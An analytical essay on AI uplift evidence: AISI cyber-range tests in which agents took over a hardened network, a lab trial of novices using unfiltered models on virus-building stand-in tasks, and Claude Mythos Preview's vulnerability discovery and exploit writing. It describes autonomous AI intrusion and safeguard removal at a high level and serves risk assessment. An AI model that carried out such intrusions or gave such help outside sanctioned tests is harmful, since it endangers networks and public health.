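AISI has since built harder ranges. "Doing Life" resembles The Last Ones, but every machine runs antivirus software, old and insecure communication methods are disabled, and machines must sign their network traffic to prevent tampering in transit. No model had finished it by June 2026, according to AISI's findings in the Mythos 5 system card, and the furthest any had got was step 21 of 23. An agent must complete every step to take over the network, so one that gets 90% of the way has not succeeded. It may still have broken into several machines along the way, which would matter to a real company.

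AISI's next test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, used a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

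Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence, so a lucky run can't explain these results. The network also had no planted route, which answers the common objection that agents succeed on cyber ranges by finding weaknesses the designers left for them. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents had to form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments and build their own tools. AISI hadn't seen behaviour like this in its earlier ranges.

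However, all 23 successes took place on the same network. As evidence about other companies' networks, the runs form one large group, and with ρ close to 1 they count as little more than a single observation. This matters because a mistake in the router's settings let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz's account doesn't show how the models would have done if the router had been set up correctly.

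The result is still worth keeping, because real networks have accidental weaknesses too. AISI used several frontier models to search a staging copy of its own research platform, and staff and models together found a setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. If an organisation that specialises in this kind of attack can overlook such a mistake, many ordinary companies presumably have worse ones.

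Other conditions also favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and several Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which makes login details harder to steal. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The agents only had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. AISI thinks a larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could have improved the results, so some conditions also worked against the agents.

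The most important omission was a response team. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was there to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a much shorter time, presumably from one of the fastest runs. A team that needs eight hours to react to an alert would be too late to stop a five-hour attack but might well interrupt a typical one.

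Cost is a much weaker obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. An attacker who obtained such a model without its safeguards could afford many failed attempts, provided the failures went unnoticed or there was always another company to target.

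## Virology: expert-level test scores and a laboratory trial with novices

In the hacking tests, the AI carried out the attack itself, but in biology a person usually has to do the laboratory work, so the danger depends on how much an AI can help that person. A model could answer questions about viruses very well and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab.

The best-known test of AI models' answers to virology questions is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere published in April 2025. It asks about practical problems that come up in virology experiments. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1%.

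Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialties. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The virologists averaged only 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to the internet but not to AI or colleagues. The 94% figure is a ranking, and a model can outrank nearly all the experts while still getting many questions wrong, which matters if a beginner is going to follow its advice without being able to check it.

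The result did remove a reason for reassurance. In a post for METR, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial described below explains that AI companies could once cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests as evidence that helped rule out danger. By 2025 they no longer could, but losing that evidence doesn't show that the danger is real.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Finding these errors does not directly show that the model can help a user work out why a real experiment failed. The same caution applies to the VCT, because experts wrote its questions and included the relevant facts in the right technical language. A beginner has to notice which facts matter and describe them to the model.

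### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI would help beginners do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half of the participants came from biological sciences. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

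The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use AI.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the workflow: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three.

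| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, with four people completing all three tasks compared with five in the internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

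AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group (P = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the increased chance of a false positive, and people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out.

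They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who gets far into a task has also completed its earlier steps, so a few unusually capable people can put their group ahead on many steps at once. Under a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was still between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

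Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the main result, putting that group ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can change the result.

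Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected when they chose the size of the trial. They had assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

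So if AI really had doubled the odds, the trial would still have found nothing significant 64% of the time. If AI had done nothing, it would have found nothing significant at least 95% of the time. Suppose someone thought beforehand that these two possibilities were equally likely. Learning only that the result was not significant, they should still give the doubling a probability of about

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

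The AI group's slightly lower completion rate should reduce this further, but it can't bring it close to zero.

The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers who find no significant uplift run an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data exclude it. The paper gives a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect that would be a safety concern. In the Active Site trial, the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This excludes a fivefold improvement for similar novices using those models, but not a doubling.

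Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that it helps at all. This analysis deserves less trust than the registered one because they designed it after the trial, when they found that so few people had completed the tasks. Still, a modest benefit seems to me the most likely reading of the data as a whole.

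Five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the three core tasks without AI. If the trial had included only the AI group, the press could easily have reported its four completions as proof that AI lets novices do advanced virology.

### Wrong advice

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that were the main obstacle, better models might not help much. But the models also gave a lot of bad advice.

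Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on DNA assembly, whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and 23 went on to use the wrong ones. So 41% of the recorded successes at this step were false passes, although no AI was being graded and nobody had cheated.

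Another four people chose the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 of them did. The success rate for that part may thus have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original record implied. The 29 were probably more capable than average, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice.

DNA assembly, the task on which the models' advice was poor, also kept the AI group's overall score down. The published rates imply that 14 people in that group produced the harmless virus, compared with nine in the internet group. But only four of the 14 had also managed DNA assembly, compared with five of the nine, so the AI group's lead in virus production disappeared from the main result.

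Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but correct advice on one step would not guarantee that people finish the rest.

### Novices do much better at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied the same generation of models and got a very different result. They gave 57 novices biology problems solvable at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also use several AI models. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice questions, some with AI and some without. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long task each.

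With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, making their accuracy roughly 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the virologists' 22.2%.

When Active Site gave novices AI models in a laboratory, it found no clear improvement in their ability to complete the work. Similar models had seemed to pose a serious threat because a novice using one could outscore virologists on a virology test. The studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests at least two points where a model's ability can fail to produce a real result.

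Some of a model's capability is lost when a person uses it. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. People asked the wrong questions or didn't trust correct answers. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify the problem.

More of the benefit is lost when a person tries to turn a correct answer into physical work. On a written test, a correct answer earns the mark, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the advice correctly, notice when something has gone wrong, and complete every step in the sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the same two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical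 work.

AI helped Zhang and colleagues' novices on every task set except a long virology design problem. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants had received the key scientific paper at the start, which may explain the result, since AI had no advantage in finding it. The result needs caution, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If having the paper does explain the result, some of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding information quickly. That would still help an attacker, but it would matter less to one who already had the right paper.

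The VCT is still useful as a screening test, since a model that failed it badly would probably give bad advice. But a high score doesn't set a minimum for how much a beginner will achieve.

### What forecasters expected

Most experts had expected AI to help much more. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the respondents' median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks.

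| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off in both columns, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though their medians are rough figures because there were only 17 of them. Their main mistake was to overestimate how well people would do without AI. Their two medians imply that AI would increase completions by a third, whereas the superforecasters' imply that it would double them.

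Forecasters also estimated the probability that in 2028 people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

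That change is modest for such a surprising result, but I think it is sensible, because novices' performance with AI is relevant to only part of the estimate. The estimate covers all outbreaks that people cause, with or without AI, including those from accidents at professional laboratories.

Forecasters in the survey also considered what would happen to the risk if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate for an outbreak rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original figure, although the success rate was five times higher with AI. Besides skill, an attacker needs the intention to cause an outbreak, the right materials and a way to avoid getting caught. These estimates are opinions about a hypothetical result, and nobody can check them against a record of past outbreaks caused with AI.

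### Are these the right models and the right people?

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so the result is not evidence about current ones. Even after seeing the results, forecasters expected success rates with AI to rise slowly, to 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI has tended to improve on tests faster than most forecasters expected.

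Newer evaluations come closer to laboratory work but still rely on proxies. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work, designing the experiment, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes without human guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for worrying uplift, so a high score would be hard to interpret. The test still addresses a gap in the Active Site trial, because a beginner's lack of practical skill will matter much less if models can run automated laboratories.

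The same document reports that two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards, and found that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. They deliberately used simple, open-ended questions, as someone without specialist knowledge might, so their finding is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model.

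Real experiments are also messier than many tests, and published figures usually show the results that came out well. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, partly because tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

A stronger objection to the Active Site trial is that beginners may be the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree can ask more precise questions and is more likely to spot a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that such people may gain more from AI than novices do, and that experts may use it to work in neighbouring fields. People with scientific training have carried out biological attacks before. The FBI concluded that a US government biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters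 that killed five people in 2001.

Studies of written plans offer some support. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a larger effect. Biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws, and a written plan, like a test score, is only a proxy for practical ability.

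Whether AI adds more risk through novices or through experts depends on how many of each would attempt an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for each of 100 novices, and from 10% to 30% for one trained biologist. The novices then add 0.1 expected successful attacks and the biologist adds 0.2. With 500 novices, the novices would add more than the biologist. Of the quantities in this comparison, a trial of novices can measure only the change in a novice's chance of success.

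Trials with experts would be harder to run because there are fewer experts to recruit, their skills vary widely, and novel research has no standard answer against which to judge success. The trial's co-author argues in the METR post that researchers should begin testing designs for such studies now.

It is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates what a novice attacker could do. Participants had a working laboratory, all the materials, and AI models without safety filters. They attempted the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project. The virus was also simpler to make than influenza. A real novice attacker would probably find the work harder.

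On the other hand, a determined attacker might spend longer than eight weeks, learn to use AI better, and ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow. Software that connects models to laboratory equipment could make their advice more useful. Conditions that make a task easier tend to help both groups, so they raise success rates without necessarily exaggerating uplift. AI might help an attacker more or less with finding materials and setting up a laboratory than with the steps in the trial.

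### Acting without proof

In May 2025, before participants in Active Site's laboratory trial had started work, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the danger threshold that required these safeguards, but it had not established that the model had done so. Two months later, OpenAI gave a similar reason for its precautions with ChatGPT agent.

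Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials found that AI notably helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. A study that small can justify concern, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much AI helps, and it certainly doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon.

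The case for acting anyway rests on an ordinary rule about costs. A precaution is justified when

probability of the harm × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution

If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, only that part counts on the left-hand side.

For example, suppose that a set of safeguards costs $100 million a year, including the cost to biologists whose legitimate questions get refused, and would prevent half of all AI-assisted outbreaks. If such an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, the safeguards are worthwhile when the yearly probability of one is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Forecasters' median estimate for all large human-caused outbreaks was 0.2% after the trial, so the safeguards would pay for themselves if AI accounted for more than a tenth of that risk. Nobody knows AI's share, but more than a tenth doesn't seem far-fetched.

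In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the total risk at 0.005% or lower. If they are right, by the same calculation these safeguards would cost too much even if AI were behind every outbreak. It also matters whether the safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, although few of them used Claude Opus 4, and answering test questions is not the same as asking for help with a weapon. If the safeguards prevented only a tenth of AI-assisted outbreaks, the probability would have to exceed 0.1% to justify the same cost.

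This kind of reasoning is useful only when there is some reason to think that the probability of the loss is high enough. Critics sometimes object that it can justify any precaution if the possible loss is large enough, which would be true if people could make up the probability. o3's VCT score was a reason to think the probability was high enough, because it made serious help for attackers more plausible than it had been when models scored far below experts. The Active Site result was then a good reason to lower the estimate for novices using those models, and many forecasters did so.

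None of these steps requires a lower bound, because the rule uses a best estimate of the probability. The middle value of the trial's pooled estimate is a 1.42-fold improvement, but the interval extends down to 0.74, which would mean that AI made novices less successful. A company can reasonably add safeguards because of the middle value and the possibility that the true effect is larger. But the trial doesn't prove that AI increases novices' success by any minimum amount, let alone that it adds a minimum amount of risk.

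Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should design studies to miss fewer dangers, even if that means more false alarms, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. This is good advice about when to investigate or take precautions, but more false alarms also make any single positive result weaker evidence.

Timing is another reason not to wait for proof. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Safeguards can also take months to build. The METR post therefore recommends developing them before a trial shows that they are needed, and running large trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests. Under this approach, a company could release a model between trials and strengthen its safeguards later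 if the results are worrying. That works only if the company keeps control of the model. If it releases the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded.

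## Claude Mythos Preview: from test results to effects on real software

Active Site's novices had to turn a model's advice into laboratory work, and much of the benefit was lost in that step. Claude Mythos Preview needs less human help because it can often find a flaw in a program's source code and write the exploit itself. Even its critics accept this. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells a rival system for finding flaws, but in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* he calls Mythos almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree". The disagreement is about how much this skill adds to what attackers and defenders could already do.

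### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws the software's developers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. In almost every case the paper discusses, a person had only asked the model to find a vulnerability. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

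Since nobody had found these flaws before, the model can't have memorised them. But outsiders could not easily check them, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed.

Carlini and colleagues called the flaws they described "a lower bound on the vulnerabilities and exploits" that people would identify over the following months. That is a fair claim about the number of flaws, but it isn't a lower bound on harm, because defenders can fix the flaws they find first.

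The purpose of the restricted release was to fix them first. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June, it added about 150 organisations and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

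### More flaws, and more money spent looking

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because several published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received.

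The index has the faults of the tests it combines, such as ExploitGym's disabled defences. But the lead appears on several tests with different graders, so a fault in any one test is unlikely to explain it.

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for discovering flaws, so it looked at public records from 21 organisations that had used the model. The number of serious flaws they recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 2.4 and 3.6 times the usual number. The trouble is that Glasswing gave these organisations a new model and a great deal of money to search with at the same time, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. The number of flaws found is

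flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

If the organisations searched three times as hard in May as in 2025, the yield per unit of effort rose by only about 20%, and if they searched four times as hard, it fell. A fall wouldn't prove that the model was no better, because each new search of the same code tends to find less than the last. The 21 organisations also have no comparison group of similar companies that spent as much on an older model.

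Mozilla's results come closest to the missing comparison. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The developers and most of the code were the same, and Mozilla had used Opus 4.6 first, when more of the easier flaws were still there to find. A larger search could still explain the difference, but only if it was about ten times as large.

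Other partners also reported large gains. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs, up from its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The company had also used OpenAI's models, and about 30% of the reports were wrong until it gave the models more information about its products. These companies' accounts are valuable because they know their own code, but none ran the older and newer models on equal budgets.

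Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much Mythos Preview improved the discovery of software flaws in practice. It thought the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter, both of which save scarce human time.

Later figures cast doubt on the second of those strengths. In April, reviewers paid by Anthropic had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers usually know better which parts of a program an attacker can reach, so a count of "serious" flaws based on Claude's ratings is probably too high.

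### What AISLE's tests gave the models

Mythos Preview could find many flaws and still add little danger if cheaper models would have found the same ones. Fort tested this by giving small models, which anyone can download or rent cheaply, the relevant code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, with one model working out the whole problem and another getting part of the way.

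Fort gave the small models the function that contained the flaw and explained where its data came from. For OpenBSD, he also suggested considering what happens when the numbers labelling network packets wrap around, which is central to the flaw. Mythos Preview, by contrast, started with the whole project and a general request. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in a scan without this help.

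A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where FreeBSD had fixed it. When Fort repeated the test with several models, they flagged the flawed code in all 20 runs but correctly classified the fixed code as safe in only 6 of 19. A model that answers "vulnerable" most of the time will catch most flaws even if it can't distinguish flawed code from safe code. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw, a scan at these rates would raise about 680 false alarms for each real flaw it found. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code, because the fixed function, with its single added check, looks very much like the flawed one. The best of the small models also made no mistakes in three runs.

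AISLE has since answered part of the objection. In its *System Over Model*, small models running in a scanning program found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly without anyone picking out the code for them. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same program on about 50 files with two open models, and both seemed to miss the flaw at first. So someone could have found this flaw without Mythos Preview, though perhaps not reliably.

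The FreeBSD exploit was too long for the space the flaw provided, so Mythos Preview sent it in 15 pieces. Fort described the space problem to the small models and asked for solutions. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several had other plausible ideas, but he didn't test whether they worked. The comparison with older and smaller models therefore weakens Anthropic's claim about finding flaws more than its claim about exploiting them.

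### One flaw in curl, then dozens more

Sceptics most often cite curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan he received in May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. The fifth was real but of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools, and called the excitement "primarily marketing".

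Those earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easy flaws were gone when Mythos Preview scanned the code. Epoch AI inferred that the earlier tools had probably found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Still, curl's next release had a record 18 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, according to AISLE, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that by November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026. Some of the 81 came before the May scan, and developers may have introduced others after it, but the scan evidently missed many.

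In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. AISLE's system then found six vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity, and Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, scores this as six to zero. The order of the searches made that score more likely, because curl had already fixed what Mythos found, and a second tool with different blind spots will often find something after the first has stopped finding anything. A fair comparison would require running both on the same version of the code, before any fixes based on either tool's findings.

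Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project another 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, none above low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. A long list of findings can therefore include very few that would help an attacker.

### What attackers were short of

In the formula for added harm, a better model matters only if it changes the number of attacks, their success rate or the damage they do. Finding more flaws will not raise the success rate much if attackers already have more flaws than they can use.

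A shortage of software flaws does not seem to have limited most attackers in early 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit. Developers and researchers published 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. If a shortage of flaws had been limiting attackers, these numbers would probably have risen more.

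Garrity also found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, and for one of the 126 published through Glasswing. He concludes that the danger was real but overhyped. But these figures mostly cover flaws that researchers reported so that developers could fix them. They provide little evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes to light months or years after publication.

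Mythos Preview's lead is clearest in building exploits, a skill that matters most after a developer publishes a fix. An attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong, then attack everyone who hasn't installed it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems in which only 15% installed patches monthly or more often.

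Attackers are probably exploiting disclosed flaws sooner, though estimates of how soon vary widely. IAPS reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Garrity's median for the first half of 2026 is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The 20-hour average may be too low because the data can't yet include flaws disclosed in April 2026 that attackers first exploit in 2027.

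Defenders lacked enough people to fix the flaws. By 22 May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. It was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. About three months later, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of more than 26,000 findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, which is also under 2% of the findings.

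An attacker also has to find vulnerable machines, get in and move through the network, and earlier models could already help with that. IAPS describes a single attacker who used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In under two months, the attacker took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Such attacks were already possible, so an estimate of what Mythos Preview adds has to use them as its baseline.

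### The same skill with three different results

An invented example shows how much depends on who has the model. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each causing $100,000 of damage if it works, and 20 succeed. Of those 20 break-ins, 15 use stolen passwords or trickery and five use software flaws. A new model makes whoever has it four times as good at attacking through flaws, and it also helps defenders find and fix them. If g is the factor by which attackers improve and f is the share of the usable flaws that defenders fix, then

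break-ins = 15 + 5 × g × (1 − f)

| Who has the model | g | f | Break-ins | Change in yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0% | 20 | none |
| Attackers and defenders, with slow patching | 4 | 10% | 33 | $1.3 million more |
| Attackers and defenders, with fast patching | 4 | 70% | 21 | $0.1 million more |
| Defenders only | 1 | 60% | 17 | $0.3 million less |

The model would get the same score on a hacking test in each of the last three rows. Once attackers have it, damage falls only if defenders fix more than 75% of the flaws. More generally, f has to exceed 1 − 1/g. The 75 patches for 530 reported flaws in May put f at 14%, so an improvement of only about 16% by attackers would cancel out the benefit, even if everyone installed the patches. On these figures, Anthropic had good reason to give defenders a head start, even though nobody had measured how much harm a general release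 would cause.

The example keeps the number of attempts at 1,000, although a model that runs whole attacks could raise that too.

### Why the quiet spring proved little

Attackers mostly didn't have Mythos Preview, so the absence of a cyber catastrophe after its announcement is only weak evidence for some people's view that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that spring was 5% if the model would be disastrous in attackers' hands and 1% if it would not, both low because access was restricted. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower their probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 49% after seeing no catastrophe.

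GPT-5.5 is a better test because OpenAI released it to the public. No catastrophe followed, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI rates that model as much better at building exploits and because OpenAI's filters had blocked GPT-5.5 from making any progress in ExploitGym.

Anthropic released two stronger models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June but disabled both for all customers on 12 June. The US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved security professionals.

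Other companies' public models could also do advanced work by then. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help combine three flaws into an attack that ran code on Windows through Chrome. This took six days (The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model*, 2026), and Google has fixed all three flaws. In November, Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, described finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 sites (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). It took six hours and two free AI models. Neither case caused known harm, but both weaken the argument that only a few specialists with restricted models could find such flaws.

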